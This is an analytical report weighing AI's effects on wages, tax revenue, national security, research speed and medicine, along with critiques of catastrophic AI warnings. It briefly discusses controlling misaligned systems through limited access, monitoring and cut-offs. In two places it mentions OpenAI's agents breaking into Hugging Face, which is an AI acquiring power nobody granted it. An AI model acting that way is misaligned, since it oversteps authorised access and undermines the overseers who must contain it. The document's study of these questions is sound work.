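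Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break work down into very small mental operations and argue that a new job only combines old operations in a new way. Prompt engineering, or writing good instructions for AI, involves deciding what one wants, writing a request, and reading and judging the result, all of which people did before language models existed. On this view, if AI can do every operation, it can do a new job as soon as someone invents it, and the reinstatement effect stops working.

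In the paper's model, wages depend on whether the range of tasks AI can do grows faster than firms build machines. Machines start with 4.6 times the capacity of the whole human workforce, or about 82 per cent of the combined capacity of humans and machines. As long as AI can do less than 82 per cent of tasks, there are enough machines for all the tasks it can do. People then work only on tasks that need a human, which keeps their pay high. If AI suddenly becomes able to do 90 per cent of tasks, there are too few machines to cover them, so some people have to do work that a machine could do. Competition then lowers everyone's pay to what firms pay for a machine to do the same work, which is about 64 per cent below the starting wage on the paper's figures.

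Pay can recover if firms keep building machines. Once the machines have nine times the capacity of the workforce, they can do all of the 90 per cent of tasks that AI is able to do, and human labour becomes scarce again. But if AI can do every task, building more machines will not make human labour scarce.

| Korinek and Suh's scenario | What AI learns to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
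| Business as usual | About 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | They rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before AI can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, leaving a long tail of harder ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

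In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year while wages stay flat, so a country could become very rich as most of its people lost their earning power. Korinek and Suh do not say how likely each scenario is, and different assumptions could raise or lower the projected wages. If production depends on a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Automating research raises wages, and reserving enough jobs for humans, such as judge and priest, could also raise them.

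### How job loss could become a security problem

Job losses would affect national security most directly through taxes, which pay for armies and police as well as pensions. Anthropic (2026), in its *Economic Policy Framework*, notes that the United States taxes labour at substantially higher effective rates than capital. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits, which make up the rest of national income, at 15 per cent. If wages fall from 60 to 30 per cent of national income, tax revenue falls from 24 to 19.5 per cent of national income, just as more people need support. The economy would have to grow by about 23 per cent to raise the same revenue. The gap between the tax rates is well documented, but the fall in labour's share is a conjecture, and a legislature could raise taxes on profits if it happened.

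Job displacement has led to unrest before. Acemoglu and Restrepo recall that spinning and weaving machines displaced many artisans and triggered the Luddite riots. This example shows that displacement can lead to violence, but not how often it does or whether benefits paid in time would prevent it. Amodei adds that employment crises can spread between countries, as other economic crises do.

Wealth is already highly concentrated. John D. Rockefeller's fortune equalled about 2 per cent of US output in his day, which would be about $600 billion now, and Amodei put Elon Musk's at roughly $700 billion in January. AI had contributed little to that concentration by then. Amodei expects AI to create personal fortunes in the trillions and fears that their owners could effectively control government policy.

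*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most far-reaching argument, which starts from the claim that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies rather than income tax has much less reason to educate its people and keep them productive. Automated forces would also free rulers from the worry that troops will refuse orders to fire on a crowd. People could lose much of their influence even if they kept the vote and no AI was misaligned. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

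Their best evidence comes from countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. The comparison is imperfect, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive the change if they are already in place. The later steps, from weaker bargaining power to permanent loss of control, have no precedent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Unrest over jobs might interrupt that progress.

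Economists outside the AI safety field share a milder version of the concern. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) consider a future in which machines make human expertise economically worthless. They think the central problem would then be keeping democracy stable without a labour market that spreads income widely.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

*Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes better measurement of job loss, incentives to keep people in work, and long-term income support if demand for labour falls permanently. Anthropic's framework, published with the essay, proposes different measures for three levels of US unemployment: about 5 per cent, about 10 per cent, and above any historical peak. Anthropic also pledged $200 million, though Fortune (2026) found few details of the commitment.

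| Proposal | How it would help | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Better data on AI use and job loss | Governments could see displacement early enough to act | Data alone does not replace anyone's income |
| Wage insurance | It tops up the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs | US results are good, but Canadian and German ones are less encouraging |
| Tax credits for keeping staff | They reward firms that move people into new roles | They can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud |
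| Training grants | They prepare people for jobs that employers need to fill | Government retraining has a mixed record, and AI may learn the new job too |
| Longer unemployment benefits | They give people time to find suitable work | They only delay hardship if the work never returns |
| Capital accounts for every citizen | People would own a share of what AI earns | The accounts grow too slowly to help anyone displaced soon |
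| Universal basic income | Everyone would receive a regular payment | It is expensive and does not supply the purpose that work gives |
| Limits on the pace of displacement | Workers and employers would have more time to adapt | The economy gives up output, and foreign competitors may not slow down |

Retraining is the most familiar of these remedies, and its results depend heavily on how it is designed. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, pointed to the American scheme for workers displaced by the NAFTA trade agreement but conceded that it had failed because the benefits were too hard to get. Short programmes tied to particular employers have produced significant income gains. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, whose proposals Anthropic summarises, argues that the US tax code discourages training because a firm can immediately deduct the full cost of an AI system but faces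 limits on deducting the cost of training its staff. Changing those tax rules would help only as long as there are jobs to train for.

Anthropic would support rules on how fast firms displace workers if unemployment reached about 10 per cent, provided the rules covered every firm. Brookings, a US think tank, also includes "brakes" on automation among its strategies. Korinek and Suh calculate that slowing automation as AGI approaches could benefit workers significantly, but the economy would forgo a growing share of its potential output.

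Some measures that suit a temporary shock could make a permanent one worse. Anthropic warns that paying people through their jobs strengthens the tie between work and income, a tie that a society with little paid work would need to loosen.

Basic income loosens that tie, but paying $1,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost roughly $3.1 trillion a year before any savings on other benefits. Amodei suggests financing such payments with taxes on the companies concerned or a higher capital gains tax, and expects rapid growth to make this affordable. Even a generous payment would leave the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a government that no longer needed people's labour could later cut the payment. Capital accounts would give people property, which is harder to take away than a benefit, although governments have seized property before.

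## The case that both warnings are overstated

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, even if the technology itself improves fast. Wage insurance, basic income and treaties on training runs are all responses to changes that would come quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies with major effects, such as electricity. They mean that people can stay in control of AI as a tool without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

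### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages by which AI moves from the laboratory into the economy. Invention produces new methods, such as the language model. Innovation turns a method into a product. People and firms then start to use the product, and finally organisations change their procedures, contracts and rules to suit it. Most benefits and harms arrive in the last two stages, so the slowest stage limits how quickly they appear.

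Suppose a developer releases a model that can assess insurance claims. A software firm needs six months to turn it into a product. An insurer spends a year testing the product and training staff, then two more years rewriting its procedures, settling who is liable when a claim is wrongly refused, and satisfying its regulator. The whole change takes 42 months. If the software firm worked twice as fast, it would still take 39.

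Electricity is the standard precedent. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, once owners rearranged their buildings and work around many small motors.

Organizations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected what the doctor already suspected. Experiences like this give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly.

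Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust test scores as a guide to economic effects, because a lawyer's job does not consist of answering bar exam questions. This objection applies less to GDPval, which used real professional tasks, although its judges rated single pieces of work rather than performance over months in a job.

### The dispute over present adoption

People disagree even about how quickly AI is being adopted now. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) called the speed unprecedented. It said that 40 per cent of US employees reported using AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023, and that the internet took about five years to spread as far as AI did in two.

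Narayanan and Kapoor answered this kind of claim in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that the important facts are how long people use AI and what they use it for. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

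Those numbers are now too old to describe current use, and the first also shows how quickly a barrier can be removed. Users had to choose a thinking model from a menu until OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models then rose dramatically. Other barriers last much longer. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks.

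A slow start is also compatible with a huge eventual effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that electricity produced no measurable productivity gains for decades, so people who expect a transformation can cite the same history. The argument about jobs is therefore mainly about how quickly the change comes, since office workers could adjust over 30 years, as farming families did, but not over five. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect large changes in work. They think people will spend more and more of their time controlling AI, and they place their forecast at the aggressive end of the range of economists' forecasts.

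They add that higher productivity may not reduce the amount of work in competitive fields. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many filings, each side still needs lawyers to answer the other's. Those lawyers keep their jobs, but their clients may be no better off.

### Capability and power

On security, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world. Two copies of the same military planning system have equal capability, but a copy that can send orders to missile batteries has far more power than one that can only write recommendations. The officers who connected it to the batteries gave it that power.

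The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point about people in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He observes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But Stalin's power came largely from the state he controlled.

On this view, an organisation can keep a misaligned system safe by limiting its power. It can give the system only the access each task needs, monitor it, and install cut-offs that work regardless of its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think control without alignment is possible and not especially hard. They would concentrate on making society more resilient to attacks and accidents, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do serious harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

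The distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A capable system can acquire power that nobody granted it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Organisations can also hand over power quickly when they feel threatened. The Pentagon created a board to waive the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow adoption. Slow adoption also protects workers better than it protects computer networks, because a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital has no regulator to satisfy and no staff to retrain.

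### What changed in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani when the three announced a research organisation called STABL. Their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), sorts opinions by whether someone takes AI's potential to transform society seriously and whether they take the obstacles to that transformation seriously. The three say that many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, while people who want to preserve existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. They say they take both seriously, a position they consider neglected.

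| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 | Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan in November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI transformative? | Yes, like electricity | Yes | None |
| Will capabilities improve quickly? | Effects would be gradual even if they did | They expect fast improvement to continue | A possibility has become a forecast |
| Could AI automate AI research? | The field is nowhere close, and it would not lead to superintelligence | They take the prospect seriously and plan regular tests | More attention, but no agreement that superintelligence would follow |
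| How much must institutions change? | Keeping control needs no drastic policies | Adapting needs "dramatic institutional change" | A stronger call for reform, though about adapting rather than keeping control |
| What sets the pace of AI's effects? | Adoption and organisational change | Human and organisational change | None |

Narayanan and Kapoor's main concession is that they barely discussed AI self-improvement in 2025, although a footnote in their guide admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. They still reject the idea that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and they treat alignment as only one of many defences.

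They support their remaining doubt with their own test. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, but the three see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When leading agents wrote research papers for their project, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. This is good evidence that those agents could not do the whole of a researcher's job, but weaker evidence about how much they could speed up a human researcher's work. Later models may also do better, so the three plan to repeat the test.

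### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, whose work with Restrepo explains how new tasks can replace automated ones, gave the best-known numerical case for modest effects in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

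For the first term, he took an estimate that AI could affect 19.9 per cent of US tasks, weighted by value, and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years. That gives 4.6 per cent of tasks. For the second, he assumed that AI would save 27 per cent of the labour cost of each task. Labour made up about 53.5 per cent of total cost, so the overall saving was 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the two terms gives a gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade. He then cut this to about 0.53 per cent because the early evidence came from tasks that were easy to learn.

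The arithmetic is still useful, but three of the inputs describe an earlier technology:

- The 19.9 per cent came from judgements about language models of 2023, which could not work alone for hours as agents now do.
- The 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, which had to estimate the cost of building a separate system for each job. A general model spreads that cost over many jobs.
- The 27 per cent was an average from experiments in which people used early chat assistants. An agent that completes the whole task can save much more.

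Doubling all three inputs would multiply the result by eight, to 5.3 per cent over ten years, or roughly half a percentage point a year. That would be large by historical standards but far from explosive growth. The second input is the hardest to update because it depends on what firms find worth doing as well as on what AI can do, so the argument about slow adoption still applies. The formula also works best for small changes, and it leaves out new products and scientific discoveries.

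Even a small gain in productivity could cause large problems for workers. By Acemoglu's figures, firms would need about 1.2 per cent less labour for the same output (4.6 per cent of tasks times 27 per cent), and that reduction could fall heavily on a few occupations. His estimate also did not lead him to dismiss the security warning, since he later signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

### Do catastrophic warnings distract from present harms?

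Some critics are concerned less with whether the warnings are accurate than with how they affect public debate. Two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of existential risk was a convenient way to avoid the known harms of AI, including its use in war. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. An earlier article in Scientific American made a similar argument, citing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care.

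Two researchers at the University of Zurich tested the objection as a claim about public attention. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about discrimination or misinformation. Lennard's own examples support the same conclusion, because opposition to data centres and classroom AI grew during years of prominent warnings about extinction.

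However, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured opinions just after people read headlines. They do not test the objection as it applies to governments, whose time and money are more limited than a reader's concern. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes that version of the objection, noting that Britain gave its AI taskforce a mandate centred on extreme risks. A legislature can pass one law on wrongful arrests and another on dangerous models, but an official who spends the year on one has less time for the other. Even where this trade-off is real, it concerns priorities and does not show that catastrophe is unlikely.

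In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says he thinks the belief in superintelligence is directly causing harm now. He blames the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's eagerness to pass what it saw as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. He compares OpenAI's experiment to releasing experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one wins a navigation contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but still wants outsiders to intervene. His claim that superintelligence is many innovations away is weaker. He dismisses self-improvement as an idea futurists have repeated since the 1960s, but the idea's age is little evidence of whether current systems can improve themselves.

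### Do companies gain from frightening people?

When a company warns that its product is dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful. The linguist Emily Bender described such warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Warnings about jobs raise the same suspicion, because an executive who predicts that AI will replace half of junior office workers is also telling employers how much they could save. Strict safety rules might also burden smaller competitors more than the companies that helped write the rules.

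The evidence on motive is mixed, and the fear may be sincere even if the warnings may also have a commercial motive. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell during the September warnings, which is an odd result for a sales campaign, though a company might accept a brief fall in exchange for favourable rules. According to The Washington Times (2026), Coxon said the fears were "not a marketing stunt" and that executives spoke more cautiously to the press than in private. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to oversee AI, wrote that concern rises with seniority, and Fortune (2026) quoted him as also blaming commercial pressure for the decision to keep building.

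Motive matters most where nobody can check the claim. Outsiders can examine the records of an AI break-in, whatever the developer hoped to gain from publishing them, but they have no such way to check Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of human extinction. Readers therefore have good reason to ask what he and his employer stand to gain. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised Coxon on grounds unrelated to motive, for failing to say what people were supposed to do about the danger.

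The suspicion also doesn't help distinguish honest companies from dishonest ones. Axios observed that almost anything an AI company says about risk sounds suspect, because if it warns of catastrophe, people ask why it is racing to build the technology. Companies that play down the danger also have a motive, since they profit from having fewer rules. The security practitioners whose median estimate for the probability of loss of control was 33 per cent had mostly made their careers in government and had no AI products to sell.

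### Agents that speed up adoption and research

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI, unlike electricity, might redesign the workplaces that adopt it. Advanced agents might learn an organisation's habits, connect its databases, write the missing software and train its staff. They might also do the research that produces their successors.

How much this would help depends on what causes the delay. Suppose an insurer needs 24 months to install an AI system. Skilled work, such as cleaning data and training staff, takes 14 of them, and the other 10 go on regulatory approval, contracts and questions of liability. Agents that do the skilled work ten times faster cut it to 1.4 months, and the total falls to 11.4. Even infinitely fast agents could not bring it below 10. In general, if agents can do a share w of the work k times faster, then:

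overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − w + w/k)

The insurer's share is 14/24, so installation becomes about 2.1 times faster. By the same formula, agents that work ten times faster would speed up AI research 1.8 times if they could do half of it and 5.3 times if they could do 90 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect argue that the share, w, will stay well below 1, because many limits lie outside the technology. Their opponents reply that agents will keep raising w, and that competition will shorten the waiting too, since a new insurer built around AI would have no old procedures to rewrite.

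For jobs, the question would be settled by how long ordinary firms take to reorganise around a model that can do a type of work, measured from the model's release. Counts of people who have tried a chatbot cannot settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the pace if that delay shrinks with each generation of models, even in heavily regulated fields such as insurance and medicine, and right if only the skilled part shrinks while the waiting stays the same.

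For security, the more important test is whether agents can do open-ended AI research well enough to satisfy expert reviewers, and whether progress then accelerates by more than extra chips and staff would explain. A developer can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for customers or regulators. Faster research would not by itself prove that superintelligence could overcome every external limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong, so a clear acceleration would be a reason to reconsider much more than their timeline.

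## The case for the benefits in science and medicine

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow institutions to limit what AI can do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), the best-known account of AI's benefits, Amodei assumes similar limits but argues that powerful AI could still bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei thinks this would bring reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He also thinks cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95 per cent or more. Security practitioners named health more often than any other benefit.

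He calls these forecasts educated guesses, and some assume more progress than others. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for several decades. At that pace, they would fall by 87 per cent over another 100 years (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and the 95 per cent cut he forecasts would take nearly 150 years.

The forecast's 5 to 10 years start only once powerful AI exists, so the lack of such cures in 2026 is not evidence against it. Results so far can still test the reasoning behind it.

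### Returns to intelligence

An air force with more pilots than planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much more of it would help with a given task and what else the task needs. He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
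- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however intelligent they are.
- **People.** Laws govern clinical trials, and patients and governments are slow to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

He expects these limits to be tight at first and then loosen as AI finds ways around some of them, for example by developing cell experiments to replace animal experiments.

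His case for biology depends on a small number of discoveries. He estimates that scientists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene editor CRISPR, and that these arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. If AI raised the rate to ten a year, scientists would make 50 to 100 major discoveries in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because experiments and equipment still need several rounds of trial and error.

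Amodei gives three reasons to think that more intelligence would produce more of these discoveries. First, the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Second, many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Third, many began as small projects that nobody thought promising, so money alone cannot explain them.

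The evidence for each reason could have another explanation. The same people may succeed repeatedly because their first success brought them better laboratories. Amodei says that promising work often waited years for support from other scientists, as mRNA vaccines did. An AI system with the same idea might have waited too, because the delay came from a lack of support rather than a lack of intelligence.

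The forecast also assumes that the rest of biology speeds up along with the major discoveries. If those discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace, the whole field moves 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress instead of 100.

### Mathematics moved first

The clearest results so far are in mathematics, where most of Amodei's limits hardly apply. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described that proof and several others in *The Mathocalypse*. OpenAI also released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside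 experts accepted it in November, though Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on. The Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, was settled the same month, also with AI's help.

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a program such as Lean check that every step follows from the ones before. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu, an economist at Google, told Hall that biology is different because someone has to make a protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system to find out whether a prediction about its function is correct.

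Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 candidate answers, one of them correct. A proof checker that takes ten seconds per candidate can check them all in under three hours. A laboratory that tests 20 candidates at a time, in six-week batches, needs nearly six years. Quick checking also helps during training, because developers can reward a model for millions of correct proofs without paying anyone to read them. The checker rarely accepts an invalid proof, but people still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

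These proofs support Amodei's claim that more intelligence can bring very large returns where little else limits progress, but they don't show that the same will happen in a hospital.

### A pattern in the DNA of viruses

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic set up a biology group to test whether general AI models could speed up the kind of discovery Amodei had described. The group's first prominent result came on 23 September. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

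About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA using RNA as a template. They picked 3,500 candidate systems from these and wrote reports on 20. One of the 20, found in viruses that infect bacteria, had a known enzyme, a partner gene next to it and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The repeats resemble the part of CRISPR that stores the guides it uses to find target DNA.

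Human scientists then tested the system in the laboratory. When a virus infected the bacteria, the cells copied the repeats into short pieces of RNA, so the repeats evidently have a function. Nobody knows what it is or has shown that the system can edit genes. Biologists were at a similar stage with CRISPR in the 1980s. Amodei's argument will look stronger if AI helps to explain this system in a year or two rather than 25 years.

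Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the team's research, but thinks it more likely that people guided the search and supplied more of the knowledge behind it than the company's account suggests. According to The New York Times, Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

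Outsiders can't yet tell who found the pattern first, because Mestre has not published his work. Even if he found it first, agents that reached it separately in 21 hours would be very useful to biologists. How much the agents did by themselves matters more for Amodei's case, and outside scientists were cautious about this. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told reporters that such systems are "really good at grunt work" when experts direct them. He also pointed out, according to Recul, that four of the six people who wrote up the discovery were senior molecular biologists.

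### How far AI-designed drugs have come

No drug discovered or designed by AI had received full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment, and the FDA should decide on it early in 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputable, because Nimbus, the company that found it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. At least two other AI candidates have failed in early trials.

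Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is not as far along in development, but AI played a larger role in its discovery. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. AI identified the protein TNIK as a promising target, then designed a molecule to block it. It took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate for further testing, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. An early safety trial in 78 healthy people followed.

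A phase 2a trial in China then gave the drug to patients. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that doctors randomly assigned 71 adults to four roughly equal groups. For up to 12 weeks, three groups took different doses of the drug and the fourth took a placebo, while everyone continued their usual medicines. The trial was designed to check safety, and patients tolerated the drug well, though a few had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

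Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients on 60 milligrams a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. A gain is encouraging in a disease that normally makes breathing steadily worse. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have produced much of the difference. Testing three dose groups also raised the chance that one would do well by luck, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer.

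AIAIAI.FYI, citing the FDA, reports that about 70 per cent of drugs in phase 1 trials pass, compared with 33 per cent in phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent in phase 3. A typical drug entering phase 2 therefore has an 8 to 10 per cent chance of passing both remaining phases. There are not yet enough results to say whether AI-designed drugs do better.

### Why instant discovery would save only one sixth of the time

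Suppose a drug programme spends 2 years on discovery and 10 on safety tests, human trials and approval. If AI made discovery instant, the programme would still take 10 years.

| What changes | Length of the programme | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 years | None |
| Discovery becomes instant | 10 years | One sixth |
| Testing and approval take half as long | 7 years | Five twelfths |
| Discovery becomes instant, and testing and approval take one year | 1 year | Eleven twelfths |

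Halving the time for testing and approval would save two and a half times as much as eliminating discovery.

The saving of one sixth applies to how long patients wait for one drug and doesn't measure how many drugs arrive each year. If AI found ten times as many good candidates and hospitals could run ten times as many trials, patients would still wait ten years for the first of them, but would then get ten times as many new drugs a year. Amodei's argument relies heavily on this kind of parallel work. But trials need doctors, money and willing patients, and a better AI model does not supply the patients.

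If testing alone took 10 years, a forecast of 5 to 10 years could not hold, even with unlimited parallel work. The forecast therefore depends on another of his claims, that testing could shrink to about a year for drugs that work very well. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and researchers need many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. Regulators also find a highly effective drug easier to approve. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks that about two months would arguably have been enough.

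The statistics support him on the benefits of a drug. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls roughly with the square of the benefit's size. If a trial needs 1,600 patients to show that a drug adds two months of life, a trial of a drug that adds eight months needs only about 100, provided that survival varies as much between patients in both trials.

Side effects are harder to rule out. When none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial of 100 people could therefore miss a fatal reaction that affects 2 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. Doctors may accept the uncertainty of a small trial for a cure for pancreatic cancer, but they are unlikely to accept it for an anti-ageing pill that healthy people would take for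 decades. The COVID vaccine trials enrolled tens of thousands of people and still produced results within months, partly because the disease was so common. Trials for slow diseases can't produce results that quickly.

AI might do as much good by choosing better drugs as by finding them faster. At the usual pass rates, about 16 drugs enter human trials for every one that gets through all three phases. If AI doubled the share that succeed in phase 2, that number would fall to about 8, even if the trials took just as long. Amodei also hopes that better cell and animal models, or even simulations, will predict more accurately how drugs work in people, which would raise the success rate and shorten development.

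### A pilot that relaxes supervision in stages

AI could improve health by making ordinary care cheaper and easier to get, even without new discoveries. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

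By the rule for side effects, if the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. After 500 without one, it could be as high as about 0.6 per cent. A 0.6 per cent error rate is probably acceptable for acne cream, where a mistake usually means a rash, but it is far too high for a drug such as warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding at the wrong dose. A similar pilot for warfarin would need many more patients in each stage, and reviewers who keep reading carefully after hundreds of correct prescriptions.

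### More ideas than laboratories can test

Scientists say AI already saves them a lot of time. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half used AI every day.

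Among the same scientists, 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), written by Google DeepMind staff, similarly identifies checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

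Scientists also spend some of the time they save checking AI's work. Of those who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of it on checking and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter, Codreanu told Hall. The survey may make AI look somewhat more useful than it is, because the researchers recruited respondents through online panels, where frequent users may be overrepresented, and because people are poor judges of how much time they save. Neither problem obviously explains the growing backlog.

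AI can lead to more discoveries even if it lengthens the queue of untested ideas. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test eight. If AI raises the number of ideas to 20, the queue grows by 12 a month instead of two, but the laboratory can now choose the best eight of 20 instead of the best eight of ten. Those eight experiments will produce more discoveries if AI helps scientists recognise the promising ideas, but scientists will gain little if it only generates more ideas of the same quality.

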